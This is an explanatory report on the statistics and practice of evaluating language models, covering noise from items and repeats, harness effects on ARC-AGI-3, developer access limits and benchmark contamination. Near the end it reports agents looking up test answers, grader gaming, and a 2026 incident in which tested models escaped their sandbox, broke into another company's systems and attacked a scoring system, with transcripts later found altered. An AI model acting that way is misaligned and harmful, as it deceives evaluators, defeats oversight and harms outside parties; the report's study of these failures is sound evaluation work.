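Running 200 items five times produces 1,000 answers, but it isn't equivalent to a test of 1,000 items. Scores vary partly because of which items are in the test (item noise) and partly because a model may answer the same item differently on another try (answer noise). If $p_i$ is the model's chance of getting item $i$ right, then with $R$ repeats

$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{R}\right)$$

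where $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is the variance of $p_i$ across the pool and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Repeats shrink only the second term. They give a better estimate of each $p_i$, but they can't show how the model would have done on items that aren't in the test.

The benefit of repeats depends on the sizes of the two terms. In an example of Miller's with evenly spread difficulty, four tries per item halve the variance, and endless tries would cut it by two thirds. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a much smaller benefit when they ran 16 real models five times on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. For the median model, item noise made up 74% of the variance of a single answer, so even endless repeats would have narrowed its interval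 by only 14%.

With that mix, five passes through our 200 items narrow the interval from ±6.4 points to ±5.7, and no number of passes would get it below ±5.5. Asking 1,000 different items once each takes the same number of answers but gives ±2.8. An evaluator who pools the answers from five passes and enters $n = 1{,}000$ in the formula will also get ±2.8, which is half the correct width. Zhou and colleagues found the same factor of two in their data. With correct intervals, they couldn't separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard.

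Item noise matters only if the score is meant to apply beyond the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory exam with published questions, where the goal is to know those questions. If our score described only our 200 items, which is not how most people read a benchmark, the interval after five passes would be ±1.4 points.

Agent tasks have more answer noise, because a small early difference can change everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In one case, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put its code in the wrong place and failed, while the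 second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Over ten runs with identical settings, a model's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With 500 tasks, answer noise therefore accounts for about half the variance of a single attempt, roughly twice the share that Zhou and colleagues found. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at that level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts account only for answer noise, so they apply to differences on those 500 tasks and would be too low for a claim about software work in general.

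Scores in this experiment still varied by similar amounts when the temperature was set to zero, so this setting did not remove the noise in the answers. Miller also advises against using it for that purpose, on statistical grounds. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly, temperature zero turns that into a certain success, and a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. Variation between repeated answers to the same question then becomes variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce.

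Repeats are more useful for comparing models than for scoring one. Similar models tend to find the same items hard, so comparing them item by item cancels much of the item noise but none of the answer noise. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise was usually the larger part of the remaining noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair needs a gap of 8 points to reach significance with one answer per problem, but only 2 to 4 points if the evaluator averages many answers. The result depends on temperature, and at 0.2 answer noise was the smaller part on one benchmark. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, which may partly explain why they found repeats less useful.

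If the two models' single answers correlate at 0.5 and the noise has the mix that Zhou and colleagues found, running our evaluator's 200 items five times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable gap from 9.1 to 7.0 points. More passes could not reduce it below 6.3, so 200 items cannot detect a 3-point gap with any number of passes. With five passes, detecting that gap takes about 1,080 items, compared with 1,830 with one pass.

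### Dividing a budget between items and repeats

If new items are free, as when the evaluator samples from a large existing benchmark, the most precise way to measure a single score is to have the model answer as many items as possible once each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam. Items account for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, so the paper's method adds items first and then varies the prompt wording.

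New items usually do cost something, and often a lot more than answers. If an item costs $c_{\text{item}}$ to write and $c_{\text{answer}}$ to run once, the budget is $n(c_{\text{item}} + R\,c_{\text{answer}})$. Zhou and colleagues show that the variance for a given budget is lowest at

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}} \times \frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{answer}}}}$$

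If an item costs $500 to write and $2.50 to put to all ten models once, as we assumed earlier, the best number of repeats is about eight. For agent tasks at $1.84 per attempt, where answer noise can be as large as item noise, it is about five. The exact number hardly matters, since choosing five instead of eight would widen the interval by about half a percent. Five passes are a sensible choice for our evaluator because, although each adds little, they cost far less than more questions. At least two are necessary, since a single pass can't separate item noise from answer noise.

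The evaluator can also vary the number of repeats from item to item. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from UK AISI that keeps sampling where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. On a test of 200 items with ten planned repeats, it removed 57% to 97% of the attempts without changing the overall conclusions. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between runs to judge how precise a result is. With 1,100 answers per model on a coding benchmark, the median width of their intervals was 30.6% smaller than with ordinary random sampling.

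### Items that come in groups

All these formulas assume that each item is a separate draw from the pool. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, or take many tasks from one software project. A model that misunderstands the passage may then lose several items at once. For groups of $m$ items whose results correlate at $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

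$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If our 200 items consisted of four questions on each of 50 passages, with $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect would be 1.9. The test would be only as precise as one with about 105 independent items, and the interval would grow from ±6.4 to ±8.8 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

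An evaluator who can't afford 200 original questions might write 20 and make ten versions of each with different names and numbers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this approach with mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten versions each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, but in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Grouping matters much less for tasks from the same software project. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two projects gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random would.

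The usual correction is to use clustered standard errors, which treat each group as the unit of sampling, but they need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu tried a related method on the ten templates, it reached 85% coverage instead of 95%. Estimating $\rho$ from other data and widening the interval accordingly worked better, but a newly written, unpublished test has no earlier results to use. Its author would do better to write questions from many different sources.

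### Very small tests

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. With few items, the approximation can fail badly. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. With 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, past the highest possible score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both problems in results from a real 20-question test of tool use. In its simulations, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items.

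They recommend the Wilson interval, which looks for every true rate that would be compatible with the observed score, and so uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the score itself. With $z = 1.96$ and an observed score $\hat{p}$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 20 out of 20, this gives 84% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20, 76% to 99%. A Bayesian interval based on the initial assumption that all success rates are equally likely gives almost the same range for 20 out of 20.

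Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no sample size above which the normal approximation is safe. For our score of 70% on 200 items, the Wilson interval is 63.3% to 75.9% and the normal interval is 63.6% to 76.4%, so the choice makes little difference. It would matter more for a score near 100%, or for a subject category with only 15 of the 200 items.

For paired comparisons they prefer a Bayesian method. Arawjo simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and found that an older formula, the Bonett–Price interval, performed better in the worst cases and ran much faster. Both works warn against the bootstrap, a popular technique that resamples the test's own results, because it makes small tests look more precise than they are. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

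### How often benchmark papers use statistics

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers came from leading conferences up to 2024, so the figure doesn't cover later work or the many benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

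Published error bars can also leave out part of the noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for basing its intervals only on differences between runs, which ignores item noise on a test of fewer than 100 tasks. Hugging Face notes that most published costs for agent tests are for single runs with limited statistical power. Official guidance is now more demanding. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells outside evaluators to consider power when they choose a benchmark, and to balance the numbers of items and repeats against their budget.

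### Fifty excellent items or 5,000 poor ones

A test of 50 excellent items can be better than one of 5,000 poor items, depending on what is wrong with the poor ones. Suppose 10% of the answer keys in the large test are wrong, so that models get no credit for correct answers to those items. A model with a true rate of 70% will score about 63%, with a standard error of only 0.7 points. The small test has no such bias, but its standard error is 6.5 points, so the two tests are about equally bad at estimating the model's true rate.

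For ranking models, however, the large test is far better. If the wrong answer keys are spread randomly, they lower every model's score but shrink a true gap of 3 points only to 2.7. A test with 5,000 shared items can still detect that gap because its threshold is 1.8 points, while a test with 50 items can detect only gaps of about 18 points or more.

Adding questions doesn't help if a fault in the benchmark favours some models over others, or if the questions test the wrong ability. For example, a language model used as a grader may give longer answers higher scores. Arawjo describes a real grader that had "substantial agreement" with human raters but still produced a false difference that looked highly significant. A larger sample would only have made that result look more certain. Bean and colleagues argue that a small, carefully sampled set of questions can measure an ability better than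 a larger one.

Better questions don't remove the luck of which ones are included in the test. For 50 excellent questions to detect a 3-point gap between models as reliably as 1,830 ordinary ones, they would have to widen the gap to 18 points. Choosing questions that separate the models sharply does help, as the 100-question version of MMLU shows, but finding those questions required earlier models' answers to the full exam. The short version also has the full exam's faults, because it only estimates a model's score on that exam. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) warn in *tinyBenchmarks* that their way of choosing questions, by past patterns of right and wrong answers, can be unreliable for unusual models, such as one specialised in a single field.

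Wang observes that nobody would complain about a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But an item that hard gives almost no information until a model solves it, and once models succeed occasionally, the usual statistics apply again. Wang suggests that small, hard tests need to get more information from each item than right or wrong. Part marks are one way to do this. If they spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance per item falls from 1/4 to 1/12, and 50 items become as precise as 150 pass-or-fail items. Even then, a 50-item test could detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

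## What outsiders can test when the developer controls access

With enough questions and repeats, an evaluator can measure precisely how well a system answered on a given day. But the developer decides who may send questions, which models they can query, how much of the model's work they see and whether the same model will still be available next month. These limits affect even our evaluator's simple 200-question test, and asking more questions doesn't remove them.

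### Permission to test

Anyone who opens an API account accepts the developer's terms of service. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using the models' output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic's commercial terms barred them from using its service to build "a competing product or service". Neither clause forbade benchmarking, but it was unclear how they applied to evaluators that also train models, such as Ai2, because a large test leaves them with thousands of a rival's answers. OpenAI also reserved the right to suspend an account if its use could cause risk or harm to the company or anyone else, which gave it a lot of discretion.

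Cloud companies that resell models have their own rules. In 2025, the service terms of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, allowed customers to run benchmarks, but anyone who published a result had to include all the information needed to replicate it and also give that information to AWS. An evaluator who withholds the questions can't meet that condition if AWS reads it strictly, though a full description of the method might satisfy a lenient reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced that the model would be available through both OpenAI's own API and AWS, so two evaluators could test the same model under different rules.

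Most evaluators have more reason to fear losing an account than being sued. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that both risks discourage safety research, especially red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They asked developers to promise not to sue people who do such research in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour), and to protect these researchers' accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour).

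A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance. They also suggested that suspended users should have an independent appeal. OpenAI responded to an early draft of their proposal by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research, though the scope remained somewhat unclear.

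A legal promise alone would leave much of the problem unsolved. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a related request to exempt researchers from the law on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from that law.

An evaluator with questions about history or accounting is unlikely to need any of this. But if the 200 questions were about computer intrusion, the traffic could look like an attack. If the evaluator lost one account partway through, they would have no reliable score for that model and would lose nine of the 45 comparisons.

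### Unreleased models and early access

Some models are unavailable even to evaluators who can pay for access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. There are good reasons for such a restriction, but it prevents most outsiders from checking claims about the abilities that worry people most. They have to rely on what Anthropic and the selected organisations publish.

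Developers often give a few outsiders early access to a model. OpenAI, for example, made GPT-6 Astra available to a limited set of organisations on launch day and to everyone else over the following days. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not". Marcus is a long-standing critic of the industry and gives no count of either group, but a developer could plausibly shape the first week of coverage by choosing the reviewers, even if every reviewer is honest.

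Testers with early access can still publish results the developer doesn't welcome. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, gave GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark under two different setups. ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's announcement gave the 99.9%.

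Early testers may also have used a slightly different model from the one that went on sale. After the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, many users were less impressed than the first reviewers. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee attributed part of the difference to changes made in the last days before launch, after some users had received early access. Nobody had run new tests in between. An evaluator with early access can guard against this by testing again once the model is on sale. Repeating our 200 questions would cost about $50 per model.

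### Hidden prompts, reasoning and filters

Before an evaluator gets an answer, the developer may put its own instructions in front of the prompt, run a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, or pass the request to another model. Evaluators also rarely see the full reasoning behind an answer, which developers hide partly because rivals could train their own models on it. TecStudio reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and that in OpenAI's own tests only 1% of attempts to extract the models' hidden reasoning succeeded.

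Limiting what outsiders can see protects the developer's work, but it makes test results harder to interpret. If a model answers a hard question correctly, the evaluator can't tell whether the model worked out the answer, guessed it or remembered it. If the answer is blank, the cause could be a filter, a technical fault or a model that ran out of tokens while reasoning.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, launched with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A test of Fable 5 could therefore include answers that Fable 5 didn't write. If the safeguards divert a share $f$ of the items, the score is

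$$S = (1-f)\,s_{\text{strong}} + f\,s_{\text{weak}}$$

where $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the stronger model's success rate on the items it keeps and $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weaker model's rate on the rest. Suppose the safeguards divert 20 of our 200 questions. If the stronger model gets 80% of the other 180 right and the weaker one gets half of its 20, the score is 77%. If the stronger model would also have got 80% of the diverted questions, the diversion costs 3 points. In a test of computer security where the safeguards divert half the questions, the same success rates give 65%, and the loss is 15 points.

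The 77% is a fair score for the product, since customers who ask those questions get those answers. But it is a poor measure of what the stronger model could do if someone got past the safeguards, which evaluators of dangerous abilities need to know. Only the developer can grant the safeguard-free access needed to measure that. Evaluators can at least label their results. Artificial Analysis, for example, includes "Default Fallback" in the name of its entry for the later Claude Fable 5.2, presumably to show that it tested the model with this kind of rerouting in place.

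### Models that change or disappear

A developer may be able to keep a model's API name while changing the version behind it. Many developers therefore also offer dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed, but not for every model. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested six models as agents that write radiology records. They noted that OpenAI offered no dated snapshot of GPT-6.1 Sol, so the company could update the model behind that name. Anyone who repeats the experiment later might unknowingly test a different version.

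The best-known study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime, and half the numbers were. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of random guessing. The first draft had used only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a model can score well on such a list by always answering yes, so a change in its usual answer could look like a loss of ability.

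The same study gives an even clearer example of the difference between behaviour and ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the grading software couldn't run. An evaluator who compared only the two percentages would have concluded that the model had lost its ability to program.

Some changes to a model's service are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that lowered the quality of some Claude answers for several weeks that summer. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If our evaluator had run the 200 questions during that hour, about 32 would have gone to the wrong servers. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect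 the problem, even though users were complaining. Spreading the five passes over several days partly protects the results from a bad hour and gives the evaluator a chance of noticing one.

When a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat earlier tests of it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that about a hundred academic papers had used it. OpenAI then kept Codex available to researchers through an application programme, but anyone who wanted to check those papers needed the company's approval.

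### The same model at different hosts

Comparisons often include open-weight models, which anyone can download. Large ones need expensive hardware, so most people rent access from a hosting company. The host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, or run them with different software, and either can change the model's answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) devised a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester puts the same prompts to a host and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. For each prompt, the test then compares how similar the answers are within each group and between the two groups:

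$$D = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two answers from the host, $b$ and $b'$ are two from the reference copy, and the bars mean averages over all such pairs. In the simplest version, $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If the host runs the same model in the same way, answers from different groups are as similar as answers from the same group, and $D$ is close to zero. To check whether a larger value is due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups give a value as large.

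The method detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 of the services differed from those produced by Meta's released weights. The differing answers were not necessarily worse, but a score from one host may not apply to another. Outsiders have no reference copy of a commercial model, but they can save its answers from one month and use the same method to compare them with answers from the next.

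The choice of host can have a large effect on a benchmark score. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at several hosts on a 30-problem mathematics competition. The typical score was about 93% at the best hosts and 80% at Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft found that its servers were running old software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so the model used medium effort when users asked for high. Microsoft fixed the fault within days. An evaluator who tested the model only on Azure would have had little reason to doubt the 80% score.

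### How the harness changes a score

An evaluator who gets exactly the intended model still has to connect it to the test. Much depends on that step in ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest benchmark, which consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both harnesses. The standard harness works the same way for every model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

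The dispute that led to two harnesses began in July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost access to its early moves.

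OpenAI reran the games with two ordinary API settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize later gave a fuller breakdown for GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a score and a cost for every effort setting on the unpublished games:

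| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

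The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the standard harness and the adapter is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high. Effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but hardly affects it with the adapter. A model that has to reconstruct the game at every move probably gains more from thinking longer. The standard harness also cost more at every setting. On the games the model solved with both, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

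Other agent benchmarks show similar effects on cost. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 experiment in which the most expensive agent setup cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Strands' own harness, while the official score is 30.16%. Strands has an interest in reporting a high score, and the two numbers are comparable only if they come from the same games. Even so, OpenAI's experiment makes a large gain believable.

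### One harness for all or the best for each

ARC Prize built its standard harness to compare models under the same conditions. If every model gets the same minimal interface, no developer gains an advantage by building better software around its model. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. A common harness also keeps the evaluator in control. With the adapter, a block of reasoning that ARC Prize can't read passes from one move to the next, so ARC Prize has to trust that the block contains only the model's own work on the game.

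OpenAI objects that a common harness isn't neutral. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both run them that way, so OpenAI argues that a test that deletes the reasoning doesn't measure the models as people use them. There was also a dispute over equal treatment, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* says depended on whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, OpenAI's models were tested without those features, even though the same rules applied to everyone.

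François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted the point about settings and proposed a limit. Under his proposal, evaluators may use general-purpose API settings that are open to all customers and not developed for the benchmark, but not a harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. Chollet admitted that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

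The ban on benchmark knowledge guards against a real danger. In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed one of its own harnesses, used for the customer-service test TAU-bench, after finding that it leaked benchmark data. The limit is less clear for tools that are neither a plain API setting nor made for one test. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with a harness that lets it write and run code, and the model built maze solvers and other small programs for each game. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no such help.

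The choice of harness can even reverse a ranking. Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. (Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave 79% in November, which leaves the order the same.) But ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, lists GPT-6.2 first with 100% and Fable 5.2 with 97.72%, and has no column for the harness. It also combines scores from different harnesses. GPT-5.6's 7.78% in July comes from the official harness of the time, and GPT-6's 99.95% in September comes from the adapter. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, so the improvement over those eight weeks was about 55 points, which is still very large. More than a third of the 92-point rise in the table came from the change of harness.

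For someone choosing a model, a test with the developer's recommended general settings is better, because those settings are close to what the buyer will get. On ARC-AGI-3, that test no longer separates the best models, which all score between 97% and 100%. The standard harness still does, but the differences may mostly reflect how well the models manage with poor notes. That skill is interesting to researchers but matters much less to a customer whose software keeps the model's reasoning.

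ARC Prize now reports both results with labels, which is the best approach for evaluators who can afford it. The twelve runs in the table above cost about $358,000 for a single model. An evaluator who can afford only one harness should choose it based on what the test is meant to measure, and fix that choice before seeing any scores. This problem mostly doesn't affect our evaluator, because each of the 200 questions takes a single exchange and there is no earlier reasoning to lose. The effort setting, the limit on answer length and access to web search still need to be chosen with the same care.

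### What to record

Many published scores come without their settings. Eminovic and colleagues did much better with one compact table, which lists for each model the version name that the API returned on every call, the type of interface, the effort setting and the dates of the runs. Two of their open-weight models ran through a service that can pass requests to several hosts, so they fixed the host for each and turned off automatic switching to others. For the models on their own computers, they recorded the numerical precision and a digital fingerprint of the file.

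For the 200 questions, a useful record would look like this:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version name, and whether it is a dated snapshot | The developer may attach the general name to a new model |
| Provider and type of interface | Hosts and interfaces can give different answers |
| Date and time of every request | Faults may last for hours or weeks |
| Effort, temperature, token limit, tools and full system prompt | Any of these can move the score |
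| Harness version and what it keeps between steps | It can change an agent's score by tens of points |
| Refusals, blank answers, errors, retries and known rerouting | A low score may come from filters or faults |

Evaluators should also decide in advance how to score refusals. ARC Prize marks a task as incorrect when a model fails to produce a full set of answers. Suppose one model gets 130 of 200 questions right and refuses 14, while another gets 134 right and refuses none. If refusals count as wrong, the second model leads by 67% to 65%. If they are left out, the first model leads with 130 right out of 186, or 69.9%. Counting refusals as wrong suits a buyer, who needs an answer. Leaving them out better measures what the model knows, but it also raises the score of a model that refuses questions it would have got wrong. If evaluators report the number of refusals alongside the score, readers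 can calculate both results.

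## How test questions and answers leak into models

Even a carefully run and fully recorded test gives a misleading score if the model has already been exposed to the questions. Contamination occurs when test questions, their answers or close copies of them reach a model before or during the test. Researchers define contamination differently. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) counts any overlap between a benchmark and the training data, while *FictionalQA* (2025) counts only leaks that inflate the score.

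People often merge three claims: that a model saw a test item, that it can recite the item, and that its score rose because of it. A model that recites a long question word for word has almost certainly seen it, but might have answered it correctly without having seen it. A model can also gain from an item that it can't recite. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites Magar and Schwartz, who found that a model can store a test item without using it to answer.

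If a share $c$ of the items has leaked, the leak raises the score by

$$\text{inflation} = c\,(s_{\text{leaked}} - s_{\text{clean}})$$

where $s_{\text{leaked}}$ is the model's success rate on the leaked items and $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the rate it would have had on the same items without the leak. Suppose 40 of our evaluator's 200 questions leaked, and the model's success rate on them rose from 70% to 95%. The inflation is then 5 points. An outsider usually doesn't know $c$ and can never observe $s_{\text{clean}}$ directly.

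### Routes into a model

| Route | Does it need intent? | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that contain the test | No | Matching text in the training data, and sometimes a model that recites items |
| Source material that contains the answer | No | Only the source itself, which looks like any other training text |
| Rewritten or translated copies | No, though someone could make them on purpose | Text with the same meaning but few of the same words |
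| Deliberate training on the test | Yes | Unusual confidence on the leaked items, which later training can hide |
| Looking up the answer during the test | Not on the developer's part | Searches, visited pages and commands in the log of the run |

Developers train models on huge collections of web text, which can include published benchmarks. Copies of a benchmark appear in code repositories, forums and derived datasets within months of publication, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Tests with restricted access can leak too, for example when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one.

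Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent leaks if the material they are based on is already public. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a private genetics test built from published case reports. The questions have never been online, but a model trained on the reports can match the details to the answer without reasoning. This is contamination if the test claims to measure reasoning, but not if it claims to measure knowledge of genetics, because reading the reports is a fair way to gain that knowledge. Forecasting questions have a similar problem once the outcome is in the training data.

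Reworded copies of test questions are common in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, for passages with the same meaning as test items. They converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one match for all 257 problems in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 77.5% of 468 problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces. Some matches are probably coincidences, since many people write similar beginners' exercises.

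The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test that Ai2 used to evaluate the same model. Ai2 had tried to remove test items from its data, so this was presumably an accident. Outsiders could discover it only because Ai2 publishes its training data, something developers of commercial models generally don't do.

The other routes can be accidental, but a developer can also deliberately train a model on test questions, which raises its scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model (gave it further training on a small, selected dataset) using questions from six benchmarks. Its average score was 8.8 points higher than after the same kind of training without the test questions. A stronger model wrote the worked solutions used in the training, so a developer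 that had only the questions could do much the same.

### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access may find test answers online even if its training data contained none of them. CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI models, calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from grader gaming, in which an agent gets past the scoring software without doing the task.

CAISI used a language model to search its old test logs, and people checked the successful cases it found. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a secret string, GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding the string or a walkthrough online, and o3 did so once. Agents also found a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the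 fix. These counts are low, but the search may have missed some cases, and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

Agents built for web research find answers much more often. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. The agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions in one of them, MedMCQA, which contains exam questions that study websites have copied widely. The researchers estimate that such leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, but they had to assume that leaked questions were as hard as the others. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam.

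Runs vary, so a benchmark's developer can't promise that other people's runs will be free of this problem. Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators cut off network access and review the logs, but neither measure is sure to work against a very capable agent. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a computer-security benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an outside investigation concluded that they had attacked the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so the log was unreliable.

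### Ways to detect a leak

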